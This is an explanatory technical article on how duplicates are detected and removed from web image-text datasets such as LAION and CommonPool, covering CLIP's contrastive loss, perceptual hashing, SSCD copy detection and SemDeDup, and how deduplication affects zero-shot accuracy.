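# Deduplication, quality filtering and balancing of web image-text data, and their effect on vision-language models

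## How image-text models are trained and where their data come from

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that works with images and text together. Some choose the caption that fits a photograph, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Developers train them largely on images from the web paired with the text attached to them, in collections that can contain billions of pairs. People write this text for readers, shoppers and search engines, not to train models. Many captions have little to do with their pictures, the same pictures appear on thousands of sites, and a few popular subjects dominate.

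Before training, developers can remove duplicates, filter for quality (mostly by dropping pairs whose text does not fit the image), and balance the remaining data by cutting back frequent concepts while keeping rare ones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, lists deduplication and basic quality filters among the typical cleaning steps. Why any of the three steps should matter depends on how the models learn and what the raw data look like.

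### From a web page to a pool of pairs

The HTML tag for an image on a web page contains the image's address and often alt-text, which browsers show when they can't display the image and screen readers read aloud to visually impaired users. Common Crawl, a public archive that has crawled the web since 2008, publishes a snapshot about once a month, with metadata files that list these tags. Dataset builders use a program to find every image address with alt-text in the metadata, then download the images and store each one with its text.

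Many of the image-text pairs found in web crawls never reach the final dataset. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found about 88 billion distinct combinations of image URL and text in crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion pairs. They then removed unsafe material, about 19 percent of the total, and copies of their test images, and randomly sampled 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs. They published this sample, CommonPool, as a list of URLs and texts with some metadata.

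CommonPool is a candidate pool, a collection from which others select a training set, and its makers did little to clean it. One bicycle picture, for example, has the alt-text "IMG_2187.jpg". The makers removed duplicates only when both the URL and the text matched, so a picture hosted at two URLs appears in the pool twice, even if the captions are the same.

The other datasets that come up often in this field are from LAION, a group that builds open datasets. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, also collected pairs from Common Crawl but filtered them as they went. They dropped alt-texts under five characters, images under 5 kilobytes and repeats of the same address and text. They then used an existing model to discard pairs whose image and text did not match well enough, which left about 400 million pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, cut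 some 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion in much the same way. The English part of that set, LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion pairs.

After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in LAION-5B, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024. It contains about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

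### Embeddings and the contrastive loss

LAION used CLIP for its filtering, and most experiments on data selection also train CLIP models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. Both lists have the same length, so an image and a text can be compared directly.

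The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when they are pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

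Training starts with random encoders and runs in batches. From a batch of N pairs CLIP computes all N × N similarities between images and texts. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the N similarities that belong to true pairs and to lower the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which comes to more than a billion similarities per batch. The quantity that training reduces is the contrastive loss. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, it is

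$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its text, both of length 1. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$, among all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for text $i$, among all the images. A larger $t$ makes these probabilities more sensitive to differences in similarity. CLIP learns $t$ during training, starting at about 14, with a cap of 100.

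Take a batch of three invented pairs, with $t = 10$ and these similarities:

| | "dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog picture | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| bicycle picture | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| soup picture | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the dog picture, the three exponentials are $e^5 = 148.4$, $e^1 = 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$. The right caption has probability 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976, so its term in the loss is −log 0.976 = 0.025. The bicycle and soup pictures contribute 0.095 and 0.055. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.025, 0.170 and 0.025 for the three captions. The bicycle caption has the largest term because the soup picture has a similarity of 0.2 with it. The loss is the average of the six terms, 0.066.

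Now suppose the soup pair is replaced by a second copy of the dog picture, taken from another website, where its caption is "Labrador puppy by the sea". Both dog captions fit both copies, so assume that all four similarities are 0.5 and that the bicycle keeps its similarity of 0.1 with everything else. The dog picture now has two good captions, but the formula counts only one as correct. The probability of that caption drops to 148.4 / 299.5 = 0.495, and the term rises to 0.70. Four of the six terms change in this way, and the loss rises from 0.066 to 0.50.

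A better encoder would hardly lower the loss. As long as the two copies have the same embedding, they must share the probability between them, so those four terms average at least log 2, or 0.69, and the loss cannot fall below 0.46. Real copies usually differ a little, since one site may have compressed the file again and CLIP crops every image at random. The encoder can bring the loss below 0.46 only by using these accidental differences to tell the copies apart.

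A false negative is a caption that fits an image but that the training loss treats as a mismatch. *e-CLIP* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem at a Korean shopping site, where many sellers list the same product and the loss pushes the listings apart. *FFF* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2024) examined batches of 1,000 pairs from a web dataset of about 3 million and commonly found captions that were closer to an image than its own caption. Some of these were wrong matches, but many described the image accurately. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that other captions do not fit an image "noisy and imperfect". They proposed SigLIP, a variant of the loss that treats every combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question. This removes the competition between captions, but the caption of a duplicate image is still labelled "no".

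The harm duplicates do as false negatives depends on how many there are. When batches of 32,768 are drawn at random from 400 million pairs, about one in 12,000 of the batches containing an image also contains a given copy of it. An image with only one extra copy therefore almost never becomes a false negative this way, while a stock photo or logo with tens of thousands of copies often does. Every duplicate also takes up a place in training that a new image could have had.

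### Zero-shot evaluation

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it was not trained on. Radford and colleagues put each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and computed the sentence's embedding. For each image, the model predicts the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. The share of correct predictions is called zero-shot accuracy because the model was not trained on examples from that test. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, their best model reached 76.2 percent.

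Using the sentence template instead of the bare category name added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Comparisons between datasets are therefore fair only when they use the same templates.

### Joining the image encoder to a language model

CLIP ranks texts it is given but cannot generate new ones, so developers who want a model that answers questions connect an image encoder to a language model. The combination is called a generative vision-language model.

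The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each one. A small network, called a projector, adapter or merger, converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses for its tokens, the word pieces it reads and writes. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, described in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors go into the language model's input next to the tokens of the question. Meta, which reported vision experiments with its Llama 3 models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), chose a different design. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that Llama 3.2 keeps the image vectors out of the prompt. Extra layers inside the language model, called cross-attention layers, use these vectors while the model processes the text.

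Vision-language models are usually built from parts that have already been trained. The Qwen team built Qwen3-VL from a SigLIP-family encoder and a trained language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), they first trained only the merger that connects them, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector and the language model in all 210 of their models, leaving the encoder unchanged.

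Web image-text pairs can enter a generative model's training twice, first when the encoder is trained and again, as captions, when the model's parts are trained to work together. The encoder's training matters a good deal because it determines what visual information reaches the language model.

### Dataset size, samples seen and the DataComp protocol

Four quantities describe the amount of data in a training run. Pool size is the number of pairs collected, and dataset size is the number left after selection. Samples seen is the total number of pairs processed in training, counting repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so the number of epochs is samples seen divided by dataset size.

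A developer with enough compute to train on 12.8 billion samples, counting repeats, can use it to pass twice over a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs or four times over a stricter selection of 3.2 billion. CLIP was also trained on 12.8 billion samples, in 32 epochs over 400 million pairs. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a larger run of 40 billion examples, drawn from 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts.

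Gadre and colleagues built their benchmark, DataComp, on this distinction. Most benchmarks fix the data and let researchers change the model. DataComp fixes the pool, the model, the training settings and the number of samples seen, and researchers change only the dataset. They choose a subset of CommonPool, train a CLIP model on it from scratch with the supplied code, and test the result. (A separate track admits data from elsewhere.) There are four scales, and at each one the number of samples seen equals the size of the pool:

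| Scale | Pairs in pool, and samples seen | Image encoder | Compute (multiply-accumulate operations) | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4,096 |
| medium | 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4,096 |
| large | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8,192 |
| xlarge | 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 90,112 |

ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. B and L mean base and large, and the last number is the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches give finer detail but require more computation. A run at the small scale took four hours on one A100 graphics processor, while a run at the xlarge scale took 81 hours on 512 of them, which is why many data-selection experiments stop at medium or large. The ranking of selection methods at one scale is a decent but imperfect guide to the ranking at another, with correlations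 between 0.71 and 0.90.

The test suite has 38 zero-shot tasks. In 35 of them the model classifies images, from pets and traffic signs to satellite photographs and tissue samples. In the other three it matches images with texts or word associations. The main score is the unweighted average over all 38. Every model that Gadre and colleagues tested performed close to random guessing on five tasks, including counting objects and judging distances, so these tasks add little but noise to the average. Leaving them out did not change the overall findings.

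Because the training budget is fixed, a run on the whole unfiltered pool makes one pass over it, while a run on the best tenth makes ten. The two runs therefore differ in how often each pair is repeated as well as in which pairs they include. Gadre and colleagues also trained on random subsets containing 1 to 75 percent of the pool, which show the effect of using a smaller, more often repeated dataset without selecting for quality.

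## How duplicates are found among billions of images

To remove duplicates, a program needs a rule for when two images count as the same, and the rule must be practical to compute for billions of images. The strictest rules take the least computation, so developers usually apply them first and run the more demanding comparisons only on the images that remain. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline for an open dataset of about 104 million image-text pairs, built for training image generators. Matching image addresses and simple fingerprints removed about 21.6 million images, and a copy-detection model then removed another 5.2 million.

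### Addresses, file hashes and perceptual hashes

Comparing image URLs takes the least computation because the program doesn't have to open the images, but it misses copies that different sites host separately. A file hash, a short string computed from all the bytes of a file, catches some of these. Identical files always have identical hashes, so a program can find repeats by sorting the hashes. But if one site saves the picture again at a lower quality, the bytes change and the hashes no longer match.

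A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same after such changes. To compute the common version, pHash, a program turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of positions at which their hashes differ. For example, the hashes 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used this method on images from LAION-400M and counted two images as duplicates if at most 2 of the 64 bits differed.

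The hash captures only the broad layout of light and dark. Flipping or cropping an image changes that layout, so the hashes of two copies can end up as far apart as those of unrelated pictures. Unrelated pictures can also have similar hashes. Aubin and colleagues found a shoe, a pill icon and an SD card grouped together at a distance of one bit, because each was a small object in the middle of a white background. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection, scanner noise and distortion also often give two scans of the same page different hashes.

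### Copy-detection embeddings

Copy detection means recognising that two images derive from the same original, even if one has been altered. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, a widely used model for this. Researchers at Meta built it for content moderation, where users re-upload banned pictures with small edits. Under the paper's definition, two photographs of the same tower taken a second apart are not copies, because they do not derive from the same original image.

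Training SSCD requires no human labels. From each of the 4,096 images in a batch, a program makes two altered versions. It crops, flips, blurs and recolours them at random, and it sometimes rotates them, compresses them, adds text or an emoji, or blends in part of another image. The network turns each of the 8,192 versions into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training then minimises a loss with two parts. The first part is a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that it matches images with images:

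$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two versions of the same image, and $s_{i,j}$ is their cosine similarity divided by 0.05. The sum covers every other version in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions are much more similar to each other than to anything else. (When a version contains parts of two images, it has more than one correct match, and the formula changes slightly.)

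The second part spreads the embeddings out:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

For each embedding $z_i$, the minimum is the distance to the nearest embedding from a different image. The logarithm pushes embeddings apart most strongly where they are crowded, so a neighbour at distance 0.1 is pushed away ten times as hard as one at distance 1.

A copy detector should keep two different pictures of grass apart, so that one similarity threshold works for every kind of image. This conflicts with the aim of a classification model, which should place all pictures of grass close together. When Pizzi and colleagues gave more weight to the training term that spreads images apart, copy detection improved but ImageNet classification accuracy fell.

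SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100 on DISC2021, a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are altered copies of reference images. SimCLR, an earlier general-purpose model trained with a similar contrastive loss, scored 13.1. The score combines precision, the share of reported matches that are real copies, with recall, the share of real copies that the model reports, using the same threshold for all queries. In a step-by-step comparison, the spreading term raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4, more than any other change.

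SSCD largely ignores text inside images, so it does badly on pictures that are mostly text. It can also mistake different photographs of a landmark for copies, and it often misses a picture that fills only a small part of a collage. Aubin and colleagues removed pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75, the threshold that SSCD's developers recommend for 90 percent precision. They found that two bar charts made from the same template, but with different titles and data, scored 0.92, so filtering at this threshold can remove charts that are not duplicates.

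### CLIP embeddings and semantic duplicates

Many datasets come with CLIP embeddings already computed, but OpenAI's researchers found two problems with using these to find copies while they were developing CLIP. Different soccer balls, or different flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity because people would describe them in the same way. Real copies sometimes had surprisingly low similarity, for example when two programs had resized a picture of fur or stripes differently. The researchers instead trained a separate copy detector, similar to SSCD, on altered versions of images.

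When the CommonPool team removed copies of its test images from the pool, it compared CLIP with a copy detector that had won a 2021 competition. With each threshold set so that 90 percent of reported matches were correct, the copy detector found 80 percent of the copies and CLIP found 2 percent. A looser threshold lets CLIP find more copies but produces many more false matches. In a second test, on images the team had compressed, flipped, rotated, stretched or converted to greyscale, CLIP at high recall removed more than twice as much data as the copy detector.

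*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP embeddings for a different purpose, to remove repeated information whether or not the images share an origin. It distinguishes perceptual duplicates, which look identical to a person, from semantic duplicates, which look different but contain nearly the same information, such as one product photo with two different margins. Redundant images are less alike, such as photos of two golden retrievers in different parks. The method targets semantic duplicates, but only the similarity threshold separates them from redundant images, and a loose threshold removes both. Because the goal is to remove repeated information, matching photos of two different soccer balls is not necessarily a mistake.

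*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three approaches on about 6,000 records of captioned photographs and product pictures. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into one number; a perfect score is 1. The mild edits were a 12 percent crop, JPEG compression and a small change in brightness. The strong edits were a 35 percent crop, a rotation, a colour shift and a watermark, and half of the images were also flipped.

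| Method | Unedited copies | Mild edits | Strong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.600 |
| SSCD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SemDeDup | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.157 |

Under strong edits, pHash missed 4,975 of the 8,701 matching pairs. SemDeDup scored low partly because of its threshold. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using unedited images, where requiring a similarity of 0.995 worked perfectly, but few edited copies are that similar. A looser threshold would catch more edited copies, but it would also flag more pictures that only resemble each other.

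### Searching without comparing every pair

A program can find exact repeats by sorting hashes, but embeddings of copies are only close to each other, so the program has to compare them. Comparing each of n images with all the others takes about n² comparisons. Abbas and colleagues worked mainly with LAION-440M, a filtered subset of LAION-2B with 440 million pairs, which would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. At a billion per second, this would take six years.

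Their solution is to sort the images into clusters first and compare only within each cluster. They use k-means, a standard clustering method. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. The full SemDeDup algorithm is:

1. Compute the CLIP embedding of every image, ignoring the captions.
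2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. For LAION-440M, k was 50,000.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of images.
4. Treat two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a threshold chosen in advance.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the image that is least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

Dividing n images into k clusters of roughly equal size reduces the number of comparisons to about n²/k. Abbas and colleagues estimate 4.6 × 10¹² comparisons for LAION-440M, which would take under 80 minutes at a billion per second. Deduplication used about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training CLIP on the whole dataset. The algorithm misses duplicates that fall in different clusters, so using more clusters makes the search faster but misses more likely.

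The same approach works with copy-detection embeddings. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, computed SSCD embeddings, found 16,000 cluster centres from a sample of 2 million images, and searched for near-duplicates within each cluster. This removed about 20 percent of the dataset.

Other developers use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the embeddings closest to a given one without checking them all. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) used it to search all of LAION-2B on modest hardware. In their most compressed version, they trained a small network to shorten each CLIP embedding from 1,024 numbers to 128. They then grouped the shortened embeddings around 65,536 centres, so that each search covers only the nearest group or groups.

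Product quantization saved memory within the groups. Each embedding's offset from its group's centre is a list of 128 numbers. The method cuts this list into four pieces and replaces each with the one-byte label of the closest of 256 standard pieces. An image then takes 4 bytes instead of the 4,096 needed to store 1,024 numbers at four bytes each. For 2.32 billion images, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 9.5 terabytes. The job took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

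Compression distorts distances, so a fixed threshold worked poorly. Webster and colleagues instead measured the distance from each image's embedding to its own compressed version and to the compressed versions of its neighbours. If a neighbour is a copy, it should compress to nearly the same code, so the two distances should be almost equal. They counted a neighbour as a duplicate if the distances differed by less than 1 percent.

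### From matching pairs to groups

The search finds matching pairs of images, which must be grouped before duplicates can be deleted. A common method links every matching pair and treats each set of images connected by links as one group, called a connected component. Aubin and colleagues did this after retrieving the 64 nearest neighbours of every image. Linking can group all the copies of an image even when there are more than one search returns, because the lists of neighbours overlap.

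Grouping images by connected components can also join images that don't match. In an invented example with a similarity threshold of 0.75, A is a photograph of a lighthouse, C is a photograph of a sailing boat, and B is a postcard that shows both side by side. A and B have a similarity of 0.80, B and C have 0.78, and A and C have only 0.30. The first two pairs exceed the threshold, so all three images end up in one component. If the program keeps A because it has the highest resolution, it deletes B and C, and no picture of the boat remains.

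One alternative is to go through the images in order and delete an image only if it directly matches one already kept. In the order A, B, C, this keeps A and C and deletes B. But if B comes first, it keeps the postcard and deletes both photographs. The procedure that Webster and colleagues used on LAION-2B also depends on the order. Each image passes its representative on to later images that match it, so in the order A, B, C the boat ends up represented by the lighthouse.

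*CleanPatrick* (2025), which presents a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, gives a more realistic example, in which neighbouring frames in a sequence are near-duplicates but the first and last may look quite different. It still recommends merging groups based on their two most similar images, one from each group, which would put the whole sequence in one group.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of chaining with a classifier that matches records using both images and captions. The classifier made no false match among 9,494 labelled test pairs, but the connected components of its matches joined more than 7.7 million pairs of records that showed different things. One component contained 33,362 records. In one chain, a photo of people playing frisbee had another picture's caption, about a giraffe and a zebra, and the classifier linked it to the giraffe photo through that caption.

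The researchers planted such swapped captions, which made chaining more likely. SSCD, which uses only the images, had an F1 of 0.9998 on the same records with the same grouping method. Chaining is therefore much less of a risk for copy detectors on ordinary photographs than the classifier's result suggests.

Limiting groups to five records reduced the classifier's false joins from 7.7 million to 385. But the limit has to suit the data. When the researchers added groups of 10 to 40 copies, a limit of five split them and cut the F1 of the researchers' own system to 0.30. Web datasets contain much larger groups.

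### Which copy and which caption survive

Developers use different rules to choose which copy to keep. Aubin and colleagues kept the image with the best resolution and aesthetic score, and the method in *Back into Plato's Cave* keeps whichever copy comes first. In an experiment on duplicates, CommonPool's developers kept the copy whose caption best matched the image according to CLIP. Abbas and colleagues tried three rules, including random choice, and the resulting models differed by less than 0.2 points on ImageNet.

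Removing a duplicate image usually removes its caption too. Many semantic duplicates in LAION-440M are product photos from several online shops, with similar but not identical captions, so keeping only one pair discards any extra information in the others. Liu and colleagues examined 50 groups from which they had kept only the record with the highest CLIP score. Of the 187 deleted records, between 70 and 141 had a caption with a fact missing from the kept caption, depending on how strictly two AI models judged them. One deleted caption described a long-haired cat on a white bed, while the kept one mentioned a cat, a bed and a small television. Most of these captions were written by people to describe the picture. Alt-text is often less informative, so the loss on web data may be smaller.

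Their own system uses a vision-language model to compare the records in each group and keep captions that add information. In the same 50 groups, it deleted 28 records and set 26 aside for human review. Between 5 and 15 of the deletions lost a fact. They estimate that the comparisons would take 141 GPU-hours for a dataset of 580,767 records. At that rate, LAION-2B would need more than half a million GPU-hours.

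### How much duplication there is

Webster and colleagues found about 700 million duplicates in LAION-2B, nearly a third of the images, even though LAION had already removed repeats of the same URL and text. They reported a precision of 91 percent, measured against uncompressed CLIP embeddings at a strict threshold. Compression therefore did little harm to the search, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the matches a person would call copies.

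The results for LAION-440M show how much the answer depends on the threshold:

| Similarity required (1 − ε) | Data remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 79.6% |
| 0.970 | 72.1% |
| 0.930 | 63.4% |
| 0.876 | 49.9% |
| 0.835 | 39.8% |
| 0.795 | 30.5% |
| 0.740 | 19.8% |

At the strictest threshold, about 30 percent of images have at least one duplicate, but deduplication removes only 20 percent because it keeps one image from each group. As the threshold loosens, the amount of remaining data falls fairly steadily, with no clear point where the duplicates end. Abbas and colleagues therefore chose ε to get the dataset size they wanted. SSCD offers a more natural cut-off. In the data of Aubin and colleagues, most images had a similarity below about 0.5 with their nearest neighbour, and the near-duplicates formed a separate tail towards 1.

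Duplication is also very uneven. In most clusters of LAION-440M, 20 to 40 percent of the images were duplicates, but one cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

Captions repeat even more often than images. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared hashes of the captions in the English part of LAION-5B and found that 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion occur more than once, in 342 million groups of identical text. The most common caption, "Front Cover", appears about a million times.

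A shared caption is poor evidence of a shared image, since a caption such as "front cover" could describe any book. When Liu and colleagues grouped their test records by caption similarity alone, they wrongly joined all 634 labelled pairs in which different images had the same caption. They found only 328 of the 8,701 pairs that showed the same thing.

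## What removing duplicates does to accuracy

Deduplication could change a model's accuracy in several ways, most obviously by reducing how much of its training goes to repeats. Abbas and colleagues blame repeats for the slow learning they saw on data with many duplicates.

Removing duplicates also reduces false negatives, mainly for images with very many copies. The 318,000 copies of the "Image not found" icon make up 0.07 percent of LAION-440M, so a batch of 33,792 pairs, the size Abbas and colleagues used, contains about 24 of them on average. The loss pushes each copy away from the captions of the other 23. Gadre and colleagues suspected that false negatives made training fail on datasets in which they had repeated some pairs many times, but they didn't test this.

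A model may memorise a repeated image-text pair instead of learning something that helps with other images. Deduplication also changes the mix of concepts. Websites copy logos, stock photos and pictures of popular products most often, so removing the copies gives rarer subjects a larger share of the data. A loose similarity threshold strengthens this effect because it also removes different photographs of common subjects. This change can affect how well the data represent different social groups.

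Duplicates may also have some value, because removing a duplicate image usually removes its caption too. Liu and colleagues point to several projects that trained better models by giving each image more than one caption, or a more detailed one. The experiments below measure the net result of all these effects and don't separate them.

### SemDeDup on LAION-440M

Abbas and colleagues used SemDeDup, their method based on CLIP embeddings, to remove similar images from LAION-440M. They trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on the full dataset, on the smaller versions SemDeDup produced and, as a control, on random subsets. Every model trained for 32 epochs, so one with half the data also had half the training iterations. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, on ImageNet and averaged over 24 tasks, including ImageNet.

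| Data kept | ImageNet, deduplicated | ImageNet, random subset | 24 tasks, deduplicated | 24 tasks, random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.74 | – | 54.12 | – |
| 80% | 68.80 | 68.29 | 55.41 | 53.77 |
| 72% | 68.93 | – | 55.43 | – |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.66 | 66.12 | 55.66 | 52.56 |
| 50% | 68.27 | – | 52.44 | – |
| 40% | 66.90 | 64.82 | 52.91 | 51.21 |
| 20% | 60.24 | 58.86 | 49.40 | 47.73 |

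At its strictest similarity threshold, SemDeDup removes little except near-identical copies, which shrinks the dataset by a fifth and leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Removing half the data lowers accuracy by only 0.47 points, even though the threshold is then loose enough to remove many images that are merely similar. Accuracy falls quickly when more data is removed.

The higher average over 24 tasks may not reflect a real improvement. With 63 percent of the data, the average is 1.5 points above the baseline, but three tasks account for about 1.2 of those points: reading handwritten digits (the MNIST test, up 15.3 points), counting objects in computer-made scenes (up 7.7) and reading house numbers (up 5.7). Scores on such tasks vary erratically between models. MNIST accuracy was 33 percent with all the data, 49 percent with 63 percent of it, and 23 percent with half. It was 44 percent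 with a random 80 percent of the data and no deduplication.

Across the 24 tasks, the median change in accuracy was a gain of 0.4 points. Accuracy rose on sixteen tasks and fell on eight. The largest loss was 6.4 points on RESISC45, a satellite-image test, while accuracy on EuroSAT, another satellite-image test, rose by 3.7 points.

The paper also gives two different averages for the model trained on half the data. One table lists 54.59, slightly above the baseline, and another lists 52.44, well below it. The 24 individual scores average 52.44, so the claim that this model matches the baseline across tasks is doubtful.

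Deduplication has a larger advantage over random removal on six test sets of harder or unusual images, such as sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles, than it has on ImageNet. With 40 percent of the data, the model trained on deduplicated data averaged 55.2 percent on these tests and the one trained on randomly reduced data averaged 51.7, a gap of 3.5 points compared with 2.1 on ImageNet. With 20 percent, the scores were 51.2 and 46.3, a gap of 4.9 points compared with 1.4 on ImageNet. This may be because random removal thins out rare and common images alike, while deduplication mainly removes images from large groups of similar images and leaves unusual ones in place.

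Comparing deduplication with random removal isolates the effect of which images are kept, because both models train on about the same number of pairs for the same number of epochs. The comparison with the full dataset is harder to interpret because both the amount of data and the amount of training change. Long CLIP runs have diminishing returns, so a model trained on all the data for 16 epochs, or half the iterations, might also have come close to 68.74 percent, but that run is missing.

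The published learning curves don't allow a fair comparison between a finished short run and a long run at its halfway point, because the learning rate falls gradually during each run and is lowest at the end. The learning rate sets how much each batch changes the model. Training on a random 60 percent of the data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but that model had both fewer images and less training, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

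### Results on other versions of LAION

LAION-440M was unusually clean before deduplication. Its makers selected it from LAION-2B using rules that favour fairly complex captions that mention an action, and they dropped pairs whose caption mostly repeats text visible in the image. To check that this selection had not produced their result, Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on LAION-233M, the still downloadable part of LAION-400M. Training on the full dataset gave 64.62 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.61 percent for a deduplicated 55 percent of it and 61.3 percent for a random 55 percent. Deduplication again beat random removal, but accuracy fell about a point below that of the full dataset, twice the loss on LAION-440M.

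Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, reimplemented the method to reduce the compute needed for their own training runs. They cut the 377 million images they could download from LAION-400M to 199.8 million, which they call LAION-200M, and trained a CLIP model with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder for 32 epochs. Its ImageNet accuracy was 62.12 percent, compared with 62.94 percent for a published model trained on LAION-400M. It scored 0.8 to 1.0 points lower than the published model on sketches, artworks and a newer version of the ImageNet test, about the same on one set of deliberately difficult photographs, and 0.9 points higher on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions.

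This agrees with the finding on LAION-233M that removing nearly half the data and shortening training to match lowers accuracy by about a point. It is weaker evidence than the original experiment because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not train the full-data model themselves, its training set contained images that they could no longer download, and they had no equally large random subset of LAION-400M for comparison.

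The main experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues concerns a related problem, training images that resemble the test images. Deduplicating a training set doesn't solve this, because one copy of each image stays. The team found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, but for only 0.14 percent of ImageNet's own test images.

They then added the ImageNet training images to LAION-200M and removed 8.3 million images (about 4 percent) that were more similar to the test sketches than any ImageNet training image was. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Most of the removed images were not copies, but the result shows how much a score can depend on a small part of the data. An experiment on deduplication is therefore easier to interpret if the pool contains no copies of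 the test images, as in CommonPool.

### Holding the amount of training fixed

Abbas and colleagues also trained some models on deduplicated data for longer. These runs had between half and all of the baseline's iterations:

| Data kept | Iterations, relative to the baseline | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68.74 |
| 50% | 50% | 68.27 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 68.33 |
| 50% | 75% | 69.21 |
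| 50% | 100% | 68.92 |
| 40% | 100% | 68.35 |
| 60% | 100% | 69.04 |
| 70% | 100% | 69.14 |

With equal training, the best deduplicated dataset beat the full one by 0.4 points, a difference small enough that it could be noise. The model trained on half the data scored lower with 100 percent of the iterations than with 75 percent, for no obvious reason. In a separate check of models trained on 40 percent of the data, accuracy ranged from 66.56 to 67.11 percent depending only on how many clusters SemDeDup used for its search.

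The evidence that deduplication saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Training with about half the computation lowered accuracy by half a point, and deduplication itself adds only about 1 percent to the computation. With three quarters of the training, accuracy did not fall.

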